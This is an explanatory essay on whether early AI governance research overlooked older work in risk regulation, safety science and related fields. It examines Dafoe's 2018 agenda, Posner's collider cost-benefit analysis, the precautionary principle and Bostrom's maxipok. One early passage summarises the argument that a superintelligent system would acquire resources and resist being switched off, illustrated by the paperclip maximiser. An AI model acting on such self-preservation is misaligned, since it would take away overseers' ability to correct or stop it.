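# Older literatures that early AI governance research overlooked or reinvented

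## The early field, the older literatures and what counts as reinvention

AI governance is the study of the rules and institutions under which people build and use artificial intelligence, and to some degree the attempt to shape them. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from inside the field, includes norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions in its scope, for both existing and future systems. Lawyers and social scientists had studied the regulation of computing for decades, but research on how to govern much more powerful AI became a named field, with its own centres and research agendas, only between about 2013 and 2018. Much of it developed around a few institutes in Oxford and Cambridge whose main concern was the possible end of humanity.

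Critics have since charged that this early AI governance research (roughly 2013 to 2021) arrived at results that other scholars had published long before, and did not credit them. Those scholars had studied reactors, chemicals and aircraft, the agencies that regulate them, and the firms and states that decide which technologies exist. The more serious complaint is that researchers who don't know an older result probably also don't know its exceptions, which may have taken earlier scholars another twenty years to find. But it is easy to accuse a field of "reinvention", so the term needs a definition that excludes some cases.

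### The institutes at Oxford and Cambridge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an oral history by one of the institute's researchers, it brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. Its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI, and the institute only gradually settled on existential risk, meaning the risk of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI was one of several topics at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk.

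AI moved to the centre more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). The book argues that a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system told to maximise paperclip output, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering.

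Some of this was already old. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded an institute for building safe advanced AI in 2000. John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone trace this history in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues, and describe how, from the 2000s, this research used decision theory and Bayesian statistics to model AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. These tools are good for reasoning about an idealised agent, but none of them comes from studying regulatory agencies or control rooms.

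Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whose donation set it up, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. FHI lent it a manager and joined it in applying for a European grant. The application was titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", according to a 2013 progress report, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. The same report lists David Spiegelhalter, a statistician who then held Cambridge's chair in the public understanding of risk, as a member of the centre's advisory board. So the centre had access from the start to at least one person who knew the older scholarship on risk, whether or not it consulted him.

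Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, did the most to turn the subject into a field of social science. According to Lawfare's profile *Allan Dafoe*, his earlier research covered the liberal peace (the tendency of liberal states not to fight one another), reputation and honour as motives for war, and statistical methods for causal inference. He founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, inside FHI in 2018. It succeeded two research groups, founded at Yale in 2016 and at Oxford in 2017, and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

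The early field was very small. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI counted five full-time researchers and a little over ten research outputs, including the agenda in which Dafoe set out the field's questions. A wider community surrounded the salaried researchers. *Superintelligence* and the advances in machine learning after 2012 had brought in people and money, and a good deal of the money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as three ideas with separate origins that drew several communities into one.

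Early AI governance researchers did not think they were starting entirely from nothing. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said AI governance was about two years behind technical AI safety because AI researchers had noticed the problem before social scientists did. Asked whether the work merely continued earlier research on technologies such as nuclear weapons, he answered that it belonged to that conversation but that AI posed "radically different" challenges. He added that his group was engaging with "those older literatures", and gave the example that many of them had read up on the failed attempt after 1945 to put nuclear energy under international control.

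That example lies close to Dafoe's own discipline, international relations, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone was reading the literature on factory inspectors. But some researchers were reading more widely. According to the 2018 annual report, Matthijs Maas, a member of the group, had also presented work on "normal accidents" in AI, a term from safety science, and had co-written an article on vulnerability and exposure, both standard categories in disaster research. It is therefore wrong to say that the early field as a whole knew nothing of its predecessors, and the charge has to be made case by case, against particular results.

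### Five older literatures

Risk regulation is the scholarship on how law and government assess, compare and limit risks to health, safety and the environment. It formed in the late 1960s and the 1970s, while governments were creating agencies for pollution and workplace safety. In one of its founding studies, published in *Science* in 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that, for similar benefits, people in practice tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Later researchers disputed the number but kept the distinction between chosen and imposed risk.

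Researchers in regulatory studies examine how regulators and firms actually behave, and which regulatory tools work under which conditions. Political scientists and economists developed the field between the 1950s and the 1970s. Its most famous result is regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, industries acquire the regulation they are subject to and bend it to their own benefit. This happens because each firm has a great deal at stake in a rule and each consumer very little, so the firms organise and the consumers mostly don't.

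Safety science studies how accidents arise in technical and organisational systems and how to prevent them. It began between the world wars with the prevention of factory accidents and turned to whole organisations in the 1970s and 1980s, partly in response to disasters such as the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of the normal accident from that case. In some systems, the parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee, and a failure spreads faster than anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have serious accidents, however careful its staff.

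The political economy of technology is the study of how firms, states, ownership and interests shape which technologies get built and who gains from them. It draws on Karl Marx and Joseph Schumpeter, and took its modern form in the 1970s and 1980s. David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is a good example. After the Second World War, American manufacturers could automate a machine tool either by recording a skilled machinist's movements and replaying them, or by having engineers write numerical instructions in an office. The second method won, and Noble argued that this was partly because it moved control of the work from the shop floor to management, not simply because it was cheaper or better.

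Development studies, which formed after 1945 with decolonisation and the new United Nations agencies, covers how poorer countries grow, acquire technology and deal with richer ones. Around 1950 the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer argued that the prices of raw materials tend to fall over the long run relative to those of manufactured goods. A country that sells copper and buys machines must then export more and more copper for the same machine. Economists still argue about how strong the trend is, but much later work started from the underlying point that a country's place in world trade limits what it gains from other countries' technology.

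### Rediscovery is normal

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gave the name "multiples" to discoveries that several people make independently, whether at about the same time or years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Merton went further in an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

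If that is roughly right, counting the older results that reappear in AI governance would prove very little, because any new group that studies dangerous technology closely will rediscover some of what earlier groups found.

Reinvention does harm, though, when people spend their effort working out what is already known instead of extending it. This happened with Merton's own theory of multiples. Historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all arrived at it independently during the previous century and a half, and Francis Bacon had set down some of its elements 350 years earlier. Merton was bothered less by who had said it first than by the lack of progress since, as though the idea were "permanently condemned to repetition without extension".

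A missing citation can also mean that an idea has become so familiar that people no longer cite its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". For instance, the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population has adopted it. *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* (2012) gathered 1,040 articles that use some form of that term to study its use without citation of Maynard Smith's papers. On a much larger scale, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, used machine learning on the full text of papers to find places where an author plainly credits a discovery without citing the publication behind it. For influential discoveries, these hidden citations outnumber the formal ones.

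Defenders of the early field could therefore reply that everyone knew about capture and nobody needed to cite Stigler. Sometimes this will be right, but it has to be checked against the texts. Merton thought that his early work on focus groups had suffered obliteration by incorporation, but Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, found that the citation pattern did not fit. It looked more like that of a source neglected until later authors rediscovered it. In the AI case, the test is whether the text credits the older idea, even if only by name. A paper that uses the words "regulatory capture" without a reference has absorbed that idea, unlike one that works out from scratch why firms might come to dominate their regulator and presents this as a new worry about AI.

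### A test for reinvention

Reinvention here means presenting a result as new without citing the older literature that already contained it. It does not require bad faith, and most reinventors presumably don't know the older result exists.

Reinvention is easy to confuse with three other things. In independent discovery, the later researcher had no access to the earlier result. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown when he died, and the scientists who made them again can hardly be blamed for not citing him. Renaming gives an old idea a new label without claiming credit for the idea, as Merton did when he shortened "independent multiple discoveries" to "multiples". It makes the older work harder to find for readers who know only the new term. Adaptation with citation means crediting an older result and changing it to fit a new case, as most scholarship is supposed to do.

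Neither Merton nor the citation studies supply a rule for judging a single case. The yardstick for the cases that follow is a four-question test:

1. Was the older result the same? A shared topic is not enough. The claim has to match, and so do the conditions under which it holds.
2. Was it findable? It had to be in print, and a competent search or a conversation with a colleague in the right department had to be likely to turn it up.
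3. Was it left uncited? Credit in the text counts, even without a formal reference.
4. Would using it have changed the conclusion?

A paper counts as a reinvention if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. The fourth question determines whether the reinvention should matter to anyone outside the two fields. It is usually the hardest to answer, because it requires judging how the paper would have differed if its authors had read the older literature.

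In 1994, for example, Mary Tai published a method in the journal *Diabetes Care* for finding the area under a curve of blood sugar measured over time. "Tai's Model" divides the area into strips between consecutive measurements and treats each strip as a rectangle with a triangle on top. For two readings *y*₁ and *y*₂ taken a time *h* apart, the rectangle has area *hy*₁ and the triangle *h*(*y*₂ − *y*₁)/2, which add up to *h*(*y*₁ + *y*₂)/2. This is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. Readers pointed this out in the same journal within the year.

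Tai's method was identical to a rule found in any calculus textbook, which she did not cite, so this was reinvention. The older work would not have changed the areas she calculated, but it would have given her a bound on their error. For evenly spaced readings, that bound shrinks with the square of the interval *h*, so taking blood twice as often cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. Tai instead checked the method by comparing its results with areas measured from graphs, which did not give her a general account of how far to trust them.

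## Who made the charge and what the founding research agenda cited

Three statements of the charge appeared between 2021 and 2024. Their authors, most of whom worked on catastrophic risks themselves, were writing about existential-risk research or effective altruism as a whole, so how much of the criticism applies to AI governance is a separate question. The footnotes of the field's founding document, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), help answer it. In that document, Dafoe set out the questions he thought the new field should answer and tried to point readers to published work on them.

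### Three versions of the charge

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, criticised their own field. They objected to what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines three beliefs: that there is great value in humans developing into enhanced or digital beings, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the very distant future can outweigh everything else. They trace the approach to papers Bostrom published from 2002 onwards, and find it in most of the field's popular books, including *Superintelligence* and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

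Most of Cremer and Kemp's paper is about ethics and democracy, but a few pages concern neglected scholarship. They say that existential-risk researchers list hazards such as engineered pandemics and asteroids and ask how dangerous each one is, whereas people who study disasters and climate change had long asked who is exposed to a hazard and how easily it harms them. To show how little this second approach had caught on, they counted citations. In May 2021 the two papers in which Bostrom defined existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, and a 2018 article that sorts the subject by vulnerability and exposure had 24. Bostrom's papers came out sixteen and five years before that article, so the comparison doesn't prove much, and Cremer and Kemp themselves call it imperfect.

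Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a more or less fixed path whatever people decide. They think this belief explains why existential-risk researchers so often dismiss bans and moratoria as hopeless. Scholars in science and technology studies, who research how social conditions shape science and technology, mostly reject determinism. One of Cremer and Kemp's counterexamples is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 convention against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. This example does little to refute the more careful determinists, who claim that states will almost certainly build technologies that bring a strong strategic advantage, because weather modification never promised such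 an advantage.

In 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of them working on existential risk, published a critique of over 20,000 words on the Effective Altruism Forum. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. They had written most of the critique before FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement, collapsed in November 2022. They said the movement's leaders had publicly called the 2021 paper valuable and then never discussed its content in detail.

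The anonymous authors themselves put the charge more bluntly, writing that effective altruists had almost entirely ignored disaster risk reduction, futures studies, and science and technology studies, and had tried to derive their methods from first principles instead. As a result, in their view, effective altruists held many positions that specialists would consider decades out of date. The authors insist that people in the movement had never engaged with these literatures, let alone found good arguments against them. They mention a young effective altruist with a background in disaster risk reduction whom others repeatedly told to leave the field for AI alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

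One of their examples is forecasting. Futures researchers noticed in the 1960s and 1970s that numerical forecasts work badly over long periods and for rare, extreme events. Many now use scenario planning, either alongside forecasts or instead of them. In scenario planning, a group describes several very different futures and looks for plans that would hold up in all of them. Existential-risk researchers nevertheless relied heavily on numerical estimates. Nathaniel Cooke agrees with the general charge but points out that there are few ways to tell good scenario methods from bad ones, and that hardly anyone has rigorously tested whether they work. This weakens the example, because the newcomers could have learned about the limits of forecasting from the older literature but would not have found a proven replacement there.

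Cooke wrote the third and most patient statement of the charge in 2024. Nuño Sempere, who publishes a forecasting newsletter, edited it. Cooke wrote for effective altruists, the "rationalist" community of the San Francisco Bay Area, and participants in forecasting and prediction markets. Most of the text explains what these readers had missed: how disaster researchers break a risk into components, Perrow's theory of accidents, how organisations such as air traffic control keep accidents rare, and how professionals study the future.

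Cooke admits that an absence is difficult to cite. The evidence is mainly a then unpublished survey of key texts by Bostrom, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, along with the lists of interests at the movement's conferences, which named only hazards. Cooke concedes that researchers on global catastrophes have adopted one result from disaster research, which found that the fear of mass panic, often used by governments to justify emergency powers, is baseless. They call the government's reaction the "Stomp Reflex". Cooke also cites five works that apply the idea of normal accidents to AI, two of them by the GovAI researcher Matthijs Maas.

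### The demand for object-level arguments

Readers disputed the 2023 critique at length, but mostly over its proposals for running effective altruism more democratically. They disagreed less about reinvention. One commenter thought the reforms would turn the movement into just another left-wing organisation, yet agreed that effective altruists should reinvent less and use more outside expertise. Another had put questions to a series of outside experts and found that they had never thought about them, while a graduate student from within the movement was useful very quickly. If that experience was common, it partly excuses the reinvention, because an older literature can be easy to find but hard to use when its experts have not considered the case at hand.

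A sharper objection came when someone reposted the passage on reinvention together with one on the priority the movement gives to AI. The first commenter was tired of hearing that people who worry about AI are biased, too similar to one another or not respectful enough of experts, and wanted critics to argue about AI itself (the "object level", in the movement's jargon). The commenter suggested showing, for instance, that the chance of AI killing everyone this century is below 2 per cent, or that nobody can reduce it. The commenter also wanted critics to pass on any good arguments that scholars of futures studies had against the usual case for AI risk.

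A second commenter replied that this forces critics to stay inside the framework they reject, in which each risk has its own probability. A third suggested that a search for vulnerabilities might turn up something more pressing than AI. The first commenter accepted that this would count as an object-level argument if somebody named the vulnerability.

The complaint is a fair reply to people who say that the movement overrates AI. It is a much weaker reply to the charge of reinvention, which could be true even if AI is as dangerous as anyone fears. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent still has to decide, for example, whether safety inspectors should work for the state or for firms that the developers pay, and there is a lot of older research on that. But the commenter was right to ask for names. A researcher can't learn from a list of neglected disciplines which result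 would have changed which conclusion, which is the fourth question of the test for reinvention. The 2023 critique gives one or two such results and a long list. Cooke gives considerably more results, and the few people who commented on the forum did not dispute the charge.

### How far the critics had AI governance in mind

AI governance comes up in these texts mainly as an example. Cremer and Kemp come closest to addressing it when they discuss Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but he recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying the technology, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. A report for British policymakers repeated this advice. Cremer and Kemp find the advice odd, since the same field is often willing to restrict dangerous biological research. Cooke similarly remarks that effective altruists had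 only begun in the previous year or two to see the development of general AI as a human process that people could slow down.

The critics' lists of neglected fields also omit some that somebody designing an AI regulator would need. Disaster research, futures studies, and science and technology studies come up repeatedly, and Cooke adds safety science and risk analysis, but neither Cooke nor the anonymous authors list research on regulatory agencies or on how firms respond to rules. This may be because they compared existential-risk researchers with people who study smaller disasters. That comparison is natural for existential-risk research, but it leaves out much of what governing an industry involves.

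Maas, who co-wrote the 2018 article with 24 citations, was an AI governance researcher and one of the few people already doing what the critics wanted. This counts against extending the charge to AI governance without checking.

### What Dafoe cited

Dafoe's agenda has 53 pages and 118 footnotes. He warns that it is neither comprehensive nor authoritative and covers topics beyond his expertise, so a work's absence from the notes is weak evidence that he didn't know it. The notes are better evidence of what a newcomer would have read next. For other overviews of the field, he recommends only *Superintelligence* and a web page of policy resources from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk.

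The footnotes are very uneven. There are 68 in the part on the "technical landscape", which covers how AI might progress and how to make it safe. The part on politics has 26, and the part on which institutions the world should ideally have contains three. Sorted by older literature, the references look like this:

| Older literature | What Dafoe cites | What he does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety science | Perrow, a study of accidents with nuclear weapons, and several works on AI and military accidents | Applies the idea of normal accidents to software and credits it |
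| Economics of innovation races | One model of a technology race; mentions patent races without a reference | Uses the model to question a common belief about AI races |
| Political economy of technology | Economists on inequality, automation and industrial concentration | Asks who will gain from AI, but says little about how interests shape the technology |
| Regulatory studies | A reading list on industry self-regulation | One paragraph, mostly about public opinion |
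| Risk regulation | A syllabus on catastrophic risk | Nothing on how agencies assess or limit risks |
| Development studies | One article on data and economic growth | A few sentences on countries without an AI industry |

The charge fails on accidents. Dafoe warns of normal accidents and cites Perrow. His example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades and the American stock market suddenly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Automated safety mechanisms stopped the crash, which happened too fast for people to react. He also cites Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of close calls with American nuclear weapons, to show that keeping even familiar technologies safe takes a great deal of organisational effort. He is less thorough about what that effort involves, saying that reporting risks and protecting whistleblowers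 might matter but citing no research on either.

The agenda's footnotes on races are few but good. Dafoe observes that economists have a large literature of relevant models, including models of patent races, and leaves readers to find it. But he does cite a 2004 paper by the economist Johannes Hörner, in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Many early AI governance researchers believed, by contrast, that a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, which a 2013 model from FHI roughly implies. Dafoe asks whether that conclusion is robust and gives Hörner as a reason for doubt. The critics were asking for this kind of citation, in which an older result might change a newer conclusion.

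Two of the critics' other complaints don't fit Dafoe well either. He is hardly a technological determinist, since he devotes a section to avoiding or ending an AI race, with options that range from informal norms to an international agency that would itself control AI development. He also looks beyond single hazards, separating accidents with a particular AI system from "systemic risks", which arise from the interaction of many competing actors. For example, AI could make an accidental nuclear war more likely by upsetting the strategic balance faster than states can adapt their institutions. Disaster researchers would recognise this way of thinking, although he doesn't cite them.

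The gap is largest in regulation. The subsection "Public Opinion and Regulation" is a single paragraph. Dafoe cites bans on genetically modified organisms and nuclear energy as examples of the power of public opinion. He also describes how Sputnik led the United States to reorganise its technology policy in 1957 and 1958, even though the Eisenhower administration had tried to persuade the public that the Soviet satellite was unimportant. He worries that the public might push governments into "overly reactive" rules for AI. The paragraph's only footnote is to an article about Sputnik and American intelligence. Dafoe does not ask how an agency can get reliable information from firms that know more than it does, or what stops those firms from dominating it. He uses the "capture" of institutions to mean a totalitarian takeover.

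Elsewhere, Dafoe compares aligning AI to designing laws and regulations so that firms pursuing profit produce something of social value. His examples of where this went wrong include Enron's accounting, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's deception of emissions regulators. Scholars of regulation have studied such failures for decades, but he cites none of their work. In a footnote to the section on international security, he suggests studying why some private self-governance schemes succeed and others fail. He refers there to a reading list by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, so at least one person he knew of had begun to collect part of the literature.

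Dafoe could probably have found more of the older work at Oxford. In his acknowledgements he thanks Duncan Snidal, among others, for comments, conversations or related work. Snidal, an Oxford political scientist, had written extensively with Kenneth Abbott on how states, firms and campaign groups set and enforce regulatory standards across borders.

Dafoe also draws little on risk regulation and development studies. He describes the dangers of AI as negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. This is a standard starting point for regulating pollution, but he does not discuss how agencies decide how much risk to allow. He cites the syllabus on catastrophic risk by the security expert Bruce Schneier in a footnote about superintelligence. He notes that poorer countries without AI industries fear exclusion from the most rewarding part of the global value chain.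 Prebisch and Singer had a similar worry about exporters of raw materials. Dafoe refers to "high development theory" in a footnote, citing an article on data by the political scientist Steven Weber, and the only countries he names in that section are the United States, China and Canada.

Dafoe saw the danger of reinvention three years before Cremer and Kemp wrote about it. He says political scientists and economists have long studied how to build institutions that govern a population well, so AI governance researchers should learn from them and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". But the section containing this advice has no footnotes, so readers who accepted it would have had to find the relevant work themselves. He treats the effect of inequality on government the same way, saying that there is an extensive literature and that somebody should review it.

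Some of the gaps could be cases of Merton's obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so familiar that writers stop citing its source. In the agenda, Dafoe lists conditions that make states more likely to cooperate on AI, including that a state would lose little if the other side cheated, for instance because defence is easier than attack. Robert Jervis made that argument in a famous 1978 article. Dafoe, whose own field is international relations, must have known it, but he presents the list as "conjectures" and does not cite Jervis. If the same had happened with regulation, the agenda would contain regulatory ideas without references, but most of those ideas are missing too.

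By the definition used here, that makes the agenda's treatment of regulation an omission rather than a reinvention, because Dafoe does not present a theory of regulation as his own. He mostly asks questions, so any reinvention would have to be in the papers that tried to answer them. But a researcher who took up his question about overly reactive regulation in 2018 and followed his reference would have started by reading about Sputnik.

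## Catastrophe and precaution in risk regulation

The only source Dafoe cited on risk regulation in 2018 was a syllabus, but by then lawyers and economists had been arguing about human extinction for about fifteen years. They had tried putting a price on extinction and using decision rules that need no probabilities, and had found serious faults in both approaches. Existential-risk researchers had their own rule, which Bostrom called "maxipok".

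### Posner's price for the end of the world

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge who did much to bring economics into legal scholarship, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He discussed asteroid impacts, accidents in particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and concluded that all four deserved more attention. Parson (2007), in a rather exasperated review of the book titled *The Big One*, says Posner also mentioned superintelligent machines but set them aside because he thought they were decades of scientific advance away.

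Posner used ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He applied it to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Some people feared it would produce a "strangelet", a speck of matter made partly of strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, and stayed that way as it grew, it could convert the nuclei around it into strange matter until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Physicists thought each of these conditions very unlikely.

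Posner put the benefits of the collider at $250 million a year for ten years, a figure that he admitted to having "plucked" out of the air. At his discount rate of 3 per cent, a dollar a year for ten years is worth $8.53 today. He priced extinction at $600 trillion, which is six billion people at $50,000 each, doubled to allow for future generations. For the probability of a disaster, he used 1 in 10 million a year. The calculation then runs as follows:

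- Benefits: $250 million × 8.53 = $2.13 billion.
- Construction and running costs: $1.7 billion.
- Expected loss: $600 trillion ÷ 10 million = $60 million a year, and × 8.53 = $0.51 billion.
- Net value: 2.13 − 1.7 − 0.51 = −$0.08 billion, or about −$0.1 billion with Posner's rounding.

So the collider loses money, but only just. It would have broken even at a probability of about 1 in 12 million a year, and nobody could tell that apart from 1 in 10 million. The law professor Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), swapped in slightly different guesses for the benefits and the value of a life, and the collider became a clear success. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations, but restoring it doesn't change the sign. Parson tried the probabilities that physicists at the European laboratory CERN and at Brookhaven had published as upper bounds. The effect of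 each change, recalculated with Posner's discounting, is:

| Change to Posner's figures | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Johnson's guesses: benefits of $350 million a year, $35,000 per life | $0.4 billion | +$0.9 billion |
| CERN's upper bound: 1 in 500 million a year | $0.01 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| Brookhaven's revised upper bound: 1 in 500,000 a year | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
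| A conventional $5 million per life | $51 billion | −$51 billion |

Posner's oddest input is the value he puts on a life. Economists estimate it at about $5 million from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Posner cut this to a hundredth for risks below one in a million, on the grounds that people hardly care about such small risks. But the conventional method already puts a lower value on avoiding smaller risks. At $5 million per life, someone would pay $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death and 50 cents to avoid a chance ten times smaller. Posner's adjustment reduces the 50 cents to half a cent. It also has the bizarre result that an asteroid that kills everyone costs a fifth as much as one that kills 1.5 billion people. By his figures, the less deadly asteroid costs $3 quadrillion because it is likely enough to be counted at a higher value per life ($2 million).

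Posner made a stronger argument about who should judge the risk. Brookhaven's director had appointed four physicists to review the collider's safety, and Posner thought they had strong motives to let the experiments go ahead. He wanted Congress to consider a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival. He also cited a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero for a "red team" that would try to prove the experiments dangerous.

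Kapusta (2008), a physicist, replied in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that his colleagues enjoy attacking one another's arguments anyway. His example arguably supports Posner more than Kapusta. The four reviewers had pointed out that cosmic rays have bombarded the moon for billions of years without destroying it. Another group of physicists then noticed that a strangelet made on the moon's surface might break up in a second collision before it could grow.

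The physicists also tended to give small probabilities without comparing them to any benchmark. In 2002 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected that such bounds are much less reassuring when multiplied by the stakes. CERN's bound of 1 in 500 million a year amounts to 1 in 50 million over ten years. With six billion people alive, that still allows for 120 expected deaths.

### When nobody knows the probability

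Cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, and there may be no good way to estimate one for a new technology. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known. Many environmental lawyers therefore favour the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has established how likely it is.

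Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, became the best-known critic of the stronger versions of the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, written around 2002, he argued that every option carries risks, so a regulator who tried to be precautionary about everything would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. For instance, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid a meltdown may burn more coal.

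A few years later he defended a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. He argued that people underrate the expected loss from unlikely catastrophes, and that politicians put off precautions that impose costs now but bring benefits much later. Where regulators can't assign probabilities at all, he was willing to consider maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

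In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it will usually make people worse off, but he described four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same choice, since the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that it is worth eliminating even if it is unlikely. The others are fat tails, where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and Knightian uncertainty. Even there he hesitates if removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he names AI as a possible case.

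Fat tails can make a cost-benefit analysis fail even when probabilities are available. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this in 2009 in his "dismal theorem", with climate change in mind. Let consumption today be 1 and future consumption be *e*^*y*, so that a large negative *y* means ruin. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person, and economists often assume its value is proportional to consumption to the power −*η*, with *η* around 2. The amount people should give up now for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is then proportional to the average of *e*^(−*ηy*).

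If *y* follows a bell curve of known width, the probability of ruinous outcomes falls faster than their severity rises, so the average value of the extra dollar is finite. But nobody knows the width, and estimating it from limited data gives *y* a distribution with a fatter tail. Doubling the distance into that tail divides the probability density by a fixed number, perhaps 16, but squares the value of the extra dollar. The average is therefore infinite, which seems to imply that people should give up everything they have.

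Weitzman did not believe that. He concluded that an analyst has to cap the loss, for instance by putting a finite price on extinction, and that the choice of cap may largely determine the answer. Posner's $600 trillion is such a cap. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, including that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

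In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener studied the dangers that precautions themselves can create. They distinguished the "target risk", which a regulator wants to reduce, from any "countervailing risk" that the remedy introduces. They classified countervailing risks by whether they involve the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. Replacing the insecticide DDT with organophosphates, for example, left less long-lived residue in wildlife and food, but the substitutes were more likely to poison farmworkers. The new harm was of a different kind and fell on different people. Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to look for measures that reduce both risks at once and to check who bears the new one, rather than give up.

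### Bostrom's maxipok

In 2002 Bostrom proposed maxipok, a rule to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for altruists, not an absolute principle, and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

His reason was the number of people who might still be born. If at least a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives in expectation. Posner had accounted for all future generations by doubling the price. Johnson also tried counting future generations, at $129,000 per year of life for six billion people until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and got $3.87 septillion. At that price, a chance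 of disaster of about one in ten quadrillion would be enough to justify closing the collider.

Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin. He wrote that we can never rule out extinction entirely, because a physical catastrophe that began long ago in a distant galaxy might reach us at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever we do, so maximin recommends the option that is best if extinction is about to happen, which is to throw a party. Bostrom found this implausible. He mentioned in a footnote that the philosopher John Rawls had used "maximin" in another sense, for a principle about the worst-off members of society, but he cited no scholar of risk regulation there.

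Suppose a government must choose between three policies for a dangerous technology, with outcomes measured in some unit of human welfare:

| Policy | Chance of an OK outcome | Value if OK | Value if catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build quickly | 90% | 200 | 0 | 180 |
| Build slowly | 99% | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Spend the money on welfare now | 80% | 110 | 10 | 90 |

Someone who maximises expected value builds quickly (0.9 × 200 = 180). A follower of maxipok builds slowly, because that gives the best chance of an OK outcome, 99 per cent. A follower of maximin compares only the worst cases and spends the money on welfare now, because people then live a little better before the end.

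Expected value and maxipok lead to the same choice if the long-term future is enormously valuable under any policy. Adding a million to each value in the "OK" column gives building slowly an expected value of about 990,000, against 900,000 for building quickly. Maxipok works as a shortcut only if the value of futures is roughly all-or-nothing, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls "Dichotomy". In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject maxipok because people can affect the long-term future in many ways besides preventing existential catastrophe. This objection came from inside the movement and took more than twenty years to appear in that form.

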